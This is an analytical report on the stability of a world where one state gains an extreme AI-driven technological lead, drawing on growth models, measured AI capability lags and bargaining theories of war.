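# Stability of Worlds with Extreme Technological Asymmetry Between States

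## The question, the terms and a four-state example

Technological asymmetry is a gap between states in what their technology lets them produce, destroy or defend. In the late nineteenth century, European armies had machine guns and many of the peoples they fought did not. Since 1945, only a few states have had nuclear weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could open a wider gap. Suppose one state has AI that does its scientific research, runs its factories and plans its military campaigns, and most states have nothing like it. Its economy grows faster than theirs, and its weapons improve faster than anyone can copy them. What happens to the other states?

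The strong state might invade weaker states, or get what it wants by threatening them. A rival that sees the gap opening might attack while it still has a chance. Weak states might settle into lasting deference. They might also carry on much as they do today, protected by nuclear weapons, the strong state's interest in trading with them, or each other. Whether such a world would be stable depends partly on facts about AI and war, and partly on what "stable" means.

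### Three senses of stability

Scholars of international relations have long argued over which distributions of power are the most stable, but they have defined stability differently. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, defined it by four conditions: the system keeps its essential characteristics, no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and no large-scale war breaks out. By that definition, a world with one overwhelming state is unstable even without a war. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, defined stability in 1964 as durability and peaceful adjustment together. He kept only durability in 1979, and in 1993 he called his earlier mixing of peace with stability a mistake. William Wohlforth returned to both in 1999, arguing that American preponderance after the Cold War would last and keep the peace.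 The political scientist Nuno Monteiro recounts this history in *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12), an article on worlds with a single great power, and then avoids the word "stability" altogether.

Writers on AI mostly use "stability" to mean peace. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of essays, generally uses the word for the absence of conflict between states. It notes that AI might upset economies and institutions without leading to such conflict.

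In this report, "stability" can mean peace, survival or durability, and the text specifies which. Peace means that no major war happens. Survival means that no state loses its independence. Durability means that the ranking of states does not change.

Denmark in the Second World War had something like peace without survival. Germany overran it in a day, and by European standards the country came through the war almost unharmed. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, attributed this quiet to the threat of violence, which made the Danes submit. A whole world could be quiet in the same way if every weak state gave in before the shooting started. It would have almost no wars, but also few independent states.

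In the two decades after the Cold War, by contrast, the United States was the only great power, and no state came close to displacing it. By Monteiro's count, it was also at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those twenty-two years make up less than a tenth of American history but include more than a quarter of the country's time at war. Yet no state permanently disappeared through conquest, and the United States fought the 1991 war to restore Kuwait, which Iraq had annexed. Whether every state survived in the strict sense is less clear, because American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq and occupied both countries for years.

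There was only one great power during these wars, so none of them could have been between two great powers. "Major war" therefore has to include a large war between a leading state and a much weaker one. Otherwise a world with a single great power would have no major wars by definition.

Durability can fail while peace holds. The Soviet Union lost its place among the leading powers, and then dissolved, without a war between the superpowers. The US government might care mainly about durability and the Danish government about survival, and they could disagree about whether a given world is stable while agreeing on all the facts.

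### Conquest, coercion, preventive war and tribute

Conquest is taking a state's territory or government by force and keeping it. It depends on the relative strength of the two sides, and the wishes of the defeated matter only to the extent that they make the place hard to take or hold.

Coercion is getting a state to act, or to hold back, by threatening harm. The victim still makes the decision, so it has to believe that refusing will bring the harm and complying will not. Schelling compared force to taking what you want and coercion to making someone hand it over. He pointed out that opposing armies can cancel each other out, but one side's ability to inflict pain does little to reduce the other's, so a state that would lose every battle may still be able to make its enemy suffer. In practice, states often combine force and coercion. In 1847 American troops captured Mexico City, and the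 United States then traded the capital back for everything it wanted from the war.

Deterrence is a coercive threat meant to stop a state from doing something, and compellence, Schelling's term in *The Art of Commitment*, is one meant to make a state do something. Compellence is more complicated because the compelling state has to make the first move, set a deadline, and bear the strain of its own pressure until the other side gives way, whereas a deterring state can lay a minefield and wait. Schelling describes a case where compellence succeeded without shooting. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked.

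Preventive war is war begun now to avoid a worse balance of power later. It differs from conquest and coercion because the attacker may want no territory and make no demand, although it can end in an occupation. In a preemptive war, a state attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in Kreps and colleagues, uses the broader category of preventive attack, which includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. He considers it the most important path from an AI race to conflict. A state that is falling behind is the most obvious attacker, but Mueller notes that a leading state might also attack to stop others from catching up.

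A tributary relationship is a lasting, unequal one in which a weaker state defers to a stronger one but keeps its own government. Korea's kings had such a relationship with China's emperors for centuries. Unlike a coercive threat, which concerns a particular demand, tribute is a standing arrangement in which the stronger side seldom needs to make threats. In Monteiro's unipolar world, the single great power cannot control every other state, and the others act independently on issues they care about more than it does. He would call the system hegemonic if that power controlled the external behaviour of all the others, and an empire if they also lost their legal equality. A tributary relationship resembles hegemony on a small scale, because the weaker state governs itself at home but takes care abroad not to offend the stronger one. Its independence is a matter of degree, so there is no clear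 answer to whether it has "survived".

### Artificial general intelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, including research and production. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection define the term, and most of the definitions share three elements: human-level performance or better, a general range of tasks, and some autonomy. Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself. James Fearon, a political scientist in the same collection, deliberately uses the term loosely, for everything from existing models to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because people have predicted military revolutions from AI at every point in that range. Research and production matter most for the balance between states, because a state whose AI designs better weapons,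 and better factories to build them in, can use each gain to help make the next.

The extreme outcome is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" the leading AI project "to achieve complete world domination". Later writers also apply the term to governments and AI systems.

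Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives some concrete examples in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). Once AI began to improve AI quickly, the leading project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep others from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls the list speculative. It assumes that rapid progress lasts a long time and stays inside one project, and that nobody intervenes early. Other countries might intervene by threatening war, or by withholding components needed for chipmaking, until the leader shared its models.

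The bar is also high, and it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction. Schelling had made the same point about the Cold War. Nobody, he wrote, believed that the Russians could take Hawaii, New York or Chicago, but nobody doubted that they might destroy people and buildings there. The United States could likewise wreck much of Russia but had almost no prospect of conquering it. A dominant state has to take control and keep it while staying safe from retaliation. Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state do this against an enemy whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

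### Four states

Four invented states allow a comparison of these mechanisms on the same ground. They differ in two respects only, nuclear weapons and AI.

| State in the example | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI of its own | Present states that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Yes | The most advanced | United States |
| Near rival | Yes | Close behind the leader | China |
| Nuclear laggard | Yes | None | North Korea, Pakistan; more loosely, Russia |
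| Non-nuclear laggard | No | None | Most states, among them Kenya, Peru and Vietnam |

The scheme adds one division to Monteiro's. He sorts every state other than the single great power into major powers, which have a plausible chance of deterring it, and minor powers, which do not. The major powers include all the nuclear states besides the United States: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Grouping China with North Korea did little harm for his purposes, but it would with AI, because China can hope to catch up with the leader while North Korea can hope only to keep it out. Fearon judges North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States.

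Some real states fit the four-state example badly. France, Britain, India and Israel have nuclear weapons, and their AI industries are well behind those of the United States and China, which puts them somewhere between the near rival and the nuclear laggard. The non-nuclear laggards vary widely; Monteiro's minor powers range from Japan to Niue, whose economy is about a million times smaller. American nuclear guarantees also cover Japan and Germany, but not Kenya.

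Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The leader's AI therefore depends on a state that the leader could easily defeat. Holding such a chokepoint may be the best hope for a country without the best models of its own. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) recommends it particularly if AI advances quickly and the best systems stay far ahead of cheap alternatives.

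The example also leaves out companies, although Adam Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. The example is meant for comparing arguments, not for forecasting. In reality, the leader could lose its place, and AI could spread so fast that no state stays behind for long.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but that the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share of AI computing power that has gone to the United States since 2022 at 72 percent, and China's at about 10 percent. Both governments treat AI as a matter of security. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030, partly for national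 security. Under a January 2026 rule, the US government reviews exports of advanced AI chips to China case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could let through up to a million of them. In June 2026, the US government also ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order, along with a similar restriction on OpenAI's newest model. While the order lasted, allies lost access along with all other foreign users, and they depended on American AI much as de Gaulle's army had depended on American supplies.

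## How large a gap AI could open between states

The size of a technological gap, how fast it opens and how easily a state can turn it into military force all affect stability, and they do not always go together. In 1939 the United States had the largest economy in the world, but its army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers and could not have fought a major war in Europe that year. Speed matters because states that are falling behind need time to copy the leader, arm themselves or find allies. A twofold gap that opens in a year might alarm them more than a tenfold gap that opens over a century.

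### Outgrowing everyone else

A state could become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing faster than the rest. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern, because a country could then use its output to make more labour. Output would pay for computers and robots that do the work of people, and what they produced would pay for more of them, so the growth rate would rise as the economy grew. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

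His equation for this kind of growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. Differentiating gives a growth rate of k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 2 and the near rival with 1, and that k is 0.01 per year. The leader then starts out growing at 2 percent a year and the near rival at 1 percent.

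| Year | Leader's output | Near rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can describe growth only until physical limits take hold. The gap can still become enormous before then. In Davidson's example, one country is 50 percent richer than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, which puts the richer country about fourteen years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the lead stays at fourteen years. But once output doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, and the richer country has 128 times the other's output.

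The argument so far assumes that each country grows on its own. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70 percent of world output. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two thirds.

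This is the weakest step in the argument because it rests on one country, which started from a tiny share of the world economy and took four centuries to rise, part of that time before the industrial revolution. A similar rise from 25 percent would mean displacing most of the world economy, whereas an eightfold rise from 1 percent leaves most of it to others. A bloc would not need such a rise, since the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half of world output.

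### Whether the laggards could copy

Davidson finds diffusion a fairly convincing objection, because the leader has to discover new technologies and everyone else can copy them. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI the leader sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot it exports.

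The leader's own companies would speed the spread of its technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. If they sold to German manufacturers, for example, the new robots would be built in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many such sales and bear the cost of lost trade. Davidson doubts that the United States would ordinarily do this. He thinks a small group that had seized power might, as might a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

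Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that no such effort would be necessary, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Leaks would also dry up once AI systems did the sensitive work and few people knew any secrets. He estimated that a six-month lead at that pace would equal about fifty years of ordinary military progress. He argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

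Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI, which should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo agreed, but only for followers whose AI was about as good as the leader's, and he expected most to be well behind in the months that mattered. Davidson conceded that a German firm using AI six months behind the frontier might well be too slow. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out, after which the followers' AI would catch up. The followers could then compete if the leader still needed years to build its new factories. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly factories can multiply, and nobody has evidence about factories run by AGI.

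Even a very large lead could be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so nearly all of it is unclaimed. A state with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. The ranking of states would then be extremely durable, even if wars broke out or some states ceased to exist.

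### A model of leads that feed themselves

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, breaks the leader's advantage into parts and examines when it feeds itself. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, in the hardware that runs it and, in some versions, in ordinary capital. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations govern the gap in quality (Δx) and the gap in use (Δz), both in logarithms:

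rate of change of Δx = λₓΔx + βΔz

rate of change of Δz = ρΔx + λ_zΔz

The two λ terms are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λₓ is −0.14, copying halves the quality gap in about five years. If λₓ is positive, the gap widens because better AI speeds up further AI development. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

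The lead can grow even when each gap would shrink on its own, provided that β times ρ is greater than λₓ times λ_z. For example, if copying and saturation closed each gap at 20 percent a year, λₓ times λ_z would be 0.04, and the lead would widen as long as β and ρ were both above 0.2. Hardware adds another feedback loop. A shortage of chips and data centres limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, and after a while the shortage may hold back mainly the follower. Sytsma calls any situation in which such feedbacks widen an early lead until the follower cannot restore the balance in time a decisive economic advantage.

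The simulation covered 4,000 runs over twenty years, 500 for each of eight combinations of settings. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to the gap quickly or slowly. In every combination, between 20 and 24 percent of the runs converged. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income was a hundred times the follower's by year 20, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and the leader ended up about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made the large gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

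Sytsma drew most of the inputs evenly from wide ranges, because no evidence exists for several of them, so these shares are not probabilities. He drew λₓ from between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that AI progress accelerated itself in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps, which opened in nearly four in five of them and in about one in eighteen of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 depends on his assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of the follower's reach. A reader who thinks rivals will copy nearly everything should expect far fewer extreme gaps than the totals suggest.

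In Sytsma's model, when AI progress accelerated itself, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. Sytsma also tested a package of measures that the follower adopted once the leader was five times richer, including tight controls on advanced computing and hardware growth. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 6 percent of the self-accelerating cases and 68 percent of the others. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully, which could also tempt a state to attack before the gap opens.

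An earlier RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), gives a more modest figure. It compared an economy in which autonomous AI agents could replace workers and researchers with one in which AI remained a tool for people. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times larger. If the leader adopted agents and an equally rich state did not, the resulting gap would be less than half of today's gap between the United States and Britain, whose economy is about an eighth the size.

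### The lead in late 2026

The measured lead is a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies sell access to but do not release. It measures how much earlier a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since the strongest closed models are American, the 93-day figure roughly measures the near rival's lag. A laggard with no AI industry can also download a model about three months behind the best on sale, if it has the chips to run it. The leading laboratories may have stronger models that they keep to themselves, which would make the real gap larger.

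Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, which matters more directly for conflict, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, although some of the scores came from only a few tests. In April, US government testers put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that China's lag had shrunk from up to five years to a few months.

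If growth speeds up, the same lag in months could produce a much larger gap in output. Suppose that a near rival stays three months behind the leader on the same growth path. If output doubles every thirty years, the leader's economy is less than 1 percent larger than the rival's. If output doubles every year, it is about 19 percent larger, and if output doubles every month, it is eight times as large. Today's short lag is therefore reassuring only if growth stays slow or the lag shrinks as growth speeds up.

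### From wealth to force

None of these figures measures military power. Sytsma leaves open whether an economic advantage would become military dominance, which he says depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice. Even a leader that wanted to use its wealth for war would need time to build. Semiconductor plants take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, by the estimates he uses, and data centres take 1.25 to 5.5 years. Davidson estimated that physical capital might double in about a year just after AGI. He also considered a single company starting with $1 trillion of factories and machines and trying to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. It would need nine doublings, which would take nine months at one a month or nine years at one a year. He bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI, but later thought very fast doubling was more plausible once AI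 had improved itself further.

Armies also need trained people. Even with the world's largest economy, the United States landed in Normandy only four years after it began to rearm in earnest in 1940. Organisation can matter as much as equipment. In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, some with thicker armour, but Germany had concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions and linked them by radio, and France fell in six weeks. A state with AI-designed weapons would likewise have to test them, work out how to use them together, and persuade its officers to change their plans.

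AI could shorten several of these delays. A human pilot needs years of training, but a state that has trained one AI pilot can copy it to every aircraft able to carry it. Robots could build the factories that build more robots. New software could improve weapons that a state already owns, so a leader with a large arsenal would gain force faster than one starting from nothing. Superintelligent AI might almost eliminate the delay. Kokotajlo put the chance that it could design and build something like nanobots in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent.

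Cyberattacks already need no new factory and few trained people. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 published security fixes for Firefox. In offline tests and without human help, the model used the fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. The leader gets this kind of force first, but it also spreads fastest, because the near rival and both laggards can download GLM-5.3 for free.

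## Why states fight, and what inequality changes

A state far richer and better armed than its neighbours could win most wars but might seldom need to fight. War is expensive even for the winner, and a government that expects to lose has good reason to settle first. The modern theory of war starts from this observation. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars who once saw war as a pursuit of victory came to see it as a failure of bargaining.

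### The bargain that beats war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the theory its standard form. He observed that two states could have agreed beforehand on whatever division a war leaves them with, and kept the lives and money that the fighting destroyed. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, and not only that one side expected to gain from fighting.

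His simplest illustration has two people dividing $100. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The general version has two states, A and B, dividing a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. A can expect p − cA from war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. If they settle peacefully, A gets a share x and B gets the rest. Both prefer the settlement whenever

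p − cA < x < p + cB

The gap between the two limits is cA + cB, so some peaceful deal beats war for both states as long as war costs anything. If the states are equally strong (p = 0.5) and war would cost each of them 0.1, they can settle on any share for A from 0.4 to 0.6. The deal they reach depends on how they bargain. If A can make one final demand, it will ask for 0.6, and if B can make one final offer, it will offer 0.4.

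### When one side is far stronger

Let A now be the leader and B a non-nuclear laggard. A would win a war 97 times in 100 and suffer little, while B would suffer badly. The table compares this case with the case of equal states, and with a third in which A no longer cares much about the prize.

| Case | p | cA | cB | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
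| Equal states | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Extreme gap | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.17 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Extreme gap, stake worth little to A | 0.97 | 2 | 0.2 | −1.03 | −0.17 | Any |

In the second case the laggard is better off giving up everything than fighting, because a 3 percent chance of winning does not make up for the damage from a war. So it submits without a war. If the stake is its independence, it avoids war but does not survive as an independent state, as happened to Denmark in 1940.

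The third case is possible because each side's cost of war is measured relative to what the stake is worth to it. Suppose the laggard's mines are worth $100 billion to the leader and a war would cost the leader $1 billion, so that cA is 0.01. Then the leader's AI finds a cheap substitute for the ore, which cuts the mines' value to the leader to $500 million. The same war now costs twice what the leader could win, so its threat to fight is not credible and the laggard can ignore it. A laggard with nuclear weapons can also remove the threat's credibility by raising the leader's cost of war.

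This protection has limits. AI may make war cheaper as well as making foreign mines less valuable, and the threat of war becomes empty only if the stake is worth less than roughly the cost of taking it. Some stakes will also become more valuable. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that if AI adds to military power, states have a new reason to fight over whatever AI needs, and TSMC may already make Taiwan matter more to the United States. The leader can also simply take things, even when its threat of war is empty. Fearon considers a state that seizes something and leaves the other side to decide whether to go to war over it. A laggard that would lose such a war will usually let the seizure stand, even if the leader would never have fought for the same thing.

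### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

If a peaceful deal always exists, something must keep states from reaching it. One obstacle is that each government knows more than the other about its own army and how much it is willing to suffer. They could tell each other, but each has a reason to bluff to get a better deal. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings, since Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

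Fearon's formulas show how an extreme gap changes this problem. Suppose A does not know how much a war would cost B. If the two are equally strong, A's own cost is 0.1, and B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, then A does best by demanding 0.55. B fights if its cost is below 0.05, so the chance of war is one in four. Now let A be the leader, with p = 0.97 and cA = 0.01, and let the laggard's cost be anything from 0 to 0.4, again equally likely. The leader does best by demanding everything, and the laggard fights only if its cost is below 0.03, a 7.5 percent chance. The gap makes each dispute less likely to end in war. But a leader that made the same demand of a hundred laggards should expect seven or eight wars, and nobody could say in advance which ones. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that, for this kind of reason, whether a particular war starts is partly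 a matter of chance.

Disagreement about strength can be more dangerous than disagreement about resolve. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined the plan.

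A large and obvious lead leaves little room for this kind of mistake, since nobody thinks that Peru could defeat the United States. A lead in AI may be much harder to see. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that outsiders can see a data centre but not the algorithms inside it. Lindsay adds that a weapon that depends on secrecy is of little use for making threats, because revealing it lets the enemy prepare. If, in the earlier example of equal states, A has secretly built something that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.97, B would still concede at most 0.6, but A will now accept no less than 0.87. They fight unless A can prove what it has without revealing enough for B to prepare.

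The leader may not know its own strength either. In his essay in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even the planners of a complex AI-enabled operation could not reliably estimate its odds of success, because it needs thousands of steps to go right and cannot be rehearsed against the real enemy. He thinks the fear of undetected cyber intrusion could be a mild force for peace if both sides felt it, because it would make commanders less confident in any complicated attack. Shared uncertainty does not remove the bargaining range, but war becomes more likely when each side resolves its doubts in its own favour.

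Automated weapons may also hide a state's resolve. Lindsay argues that a state which sends robots risks little, so its enemy cannot tell whether it would keep fighting if the war began to hurt. The enemy may then attack civilians to find out. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack in Pakistan tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which fits this argument.

Better prediction could help prevent war. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many deaths. The evidence is weak, because such states are also richer and often have nuclear weapons. The post's author also doubts that the effect would carry over to AI, since states would work to stay unpredictable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes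 that greater capability need not remove hidden information, because incentives keep it hidden. Knowing more can even lead to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and fought once it was confident that it could not satisfy him.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two states may know everything about each other and still fight, because no court or police force can hold them to a deal. An extreme technological gap makes this commitment problem severe in one way, since the leader can always come back for more. If the laggard gives up half its territory in return for a promise that the leader will leave the rest alone, only the leader's own choice protects the rest.

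Yet the broken promise need not cause a war. The state falling behind benefits from refusing the deal only if fighting now would get it more than it will be left with later, and a state with a 3 percent chance of victory gets nothing from fighting at any time. Powell shows that a commitment problem leads to war when power shifts rapidly and by a large amount, so the danger is greatest while the gap is still opening and the state falling behind can still fight.

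Some concessions cause such a shift. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. The leader's demand that a nuclear laggard disarm would be an extreme case. By agreeing, the laggard would move into the second row of the table, where it would never again have a reason to resist.

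In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive AI lead to destroy them as independent states. They see two main obstacles. First, the penalties for breaking that promise, such as losing a large sum of money or a good reputation, may seem heavy today but trivial to a government that has become overwhelmingly rich and strong. Second, the government may change, through elections or because power alters what its members want. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could do so only if they still had enough power. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals doubt that a decisive lead is possible or expect it to be temporary, because a modest increase in trust might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

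A commitment problem can also arise without any concession, when striking first is a great advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two equal states are disputing a prize worth 1, war would cost each of them 0.1, and either would win 65 percent of the time by attacking first. Each could expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. A non-nuclear laggard isn't tempted to strike first, since it would still be far weaker after a surprise attack, so this danger lies mainly between the leader and its near rival. Fearon doubts that it often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July.

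### Stakes that cannot be divided

The two sides may also want something that cannot be shared, such as a throne. Fearon thinks this is rarely the real obstacle to a deal, because states can add money or other issues to the bargain. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A very rich leading state could do this more easily, since it could offer a laggard more for a strip of land than the land would ever earn. Money does not always settle such disputes. President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 but went to war over it the same year.

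Powell argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. The states could draw lots, with each side's chance of getting the prize equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the losses of war. They may not do this because the loser might refuse to accept the result. Under an extreme gap, the laggard is almost certainly the side that can't rely on the result. If it won the prize on its 3 percent chance, it would keep it only until the leader decided to take it.

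### Governments and peoples that do not fit the model

The model treats each state as one person who weighs the costs and benefits of war. Fearon knew that rulers often benefit from wars in which their citizens die, and he thought this very important in practice, but he left it out to see whether war could happen without it. A leading state that fought with robots would lose fewer of its citizens, so its government might threaten wars that voters would have opposed if human soldiers had to fight them. The laggard's ruler may also have different interests from the population. A ruler who expects to lose office, and perhaps be killed, for conceding may prefer a hopeless war.

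The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a useful test because the two sides were so unequal that the model seems to imply an Iraqi surrender. *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) concluded that both governments had deluded themselves, and that the theory left out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a defeated country. If occupation raises the leader's cost from 0.01 to 0.5, the value of war to the leader falls from 0.96 to 0.47, and it should accept a much smaller concession. But a high occupation cost restrains only a government that considers it beforehand, and Lake found that the American government had not.

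Debs and Monteiro replied that the Iraq War can be explained strictly within a rationalist framework, by combining uncertainty with the prospect of a shift in power. Lake answered on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that a rational model of a war is not necessarily the right one. His objection applies to the theory more widely, because almost any decision to fight can be made to look rational by choosing suitable values for p and the costs. The model can therefore be tested only where evidence other than the decision itself shows what those values were.

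The classic example is Melos, a small island and Spartan colony that had refused to join the Athenian empire. In 416 BC, according to Thucydides in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers against it. The Athenians told the Melians that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must" (translation hosted by Fordham University), and offered to let them keep their land if they paid tribute. The Melians refused. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

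A government that weighed a 3 percent chance of winning should have paid Athens the tribute it demanded. The Melians may have valued independence so highly that they thought the risk worth taking. But they also hoped that Sparta would rescue them, which would make the war partly the result of a mistake about a third state's intentions. Athens, for its part, feared that sparing Melos would look like weakness to the peoples it already ruled, so it had a reason to fight beyond the value of the island. A state far ahead of its neighbors in technology could have the same motive, and might fight over something worthless to it to deter the others from refusing its demands.

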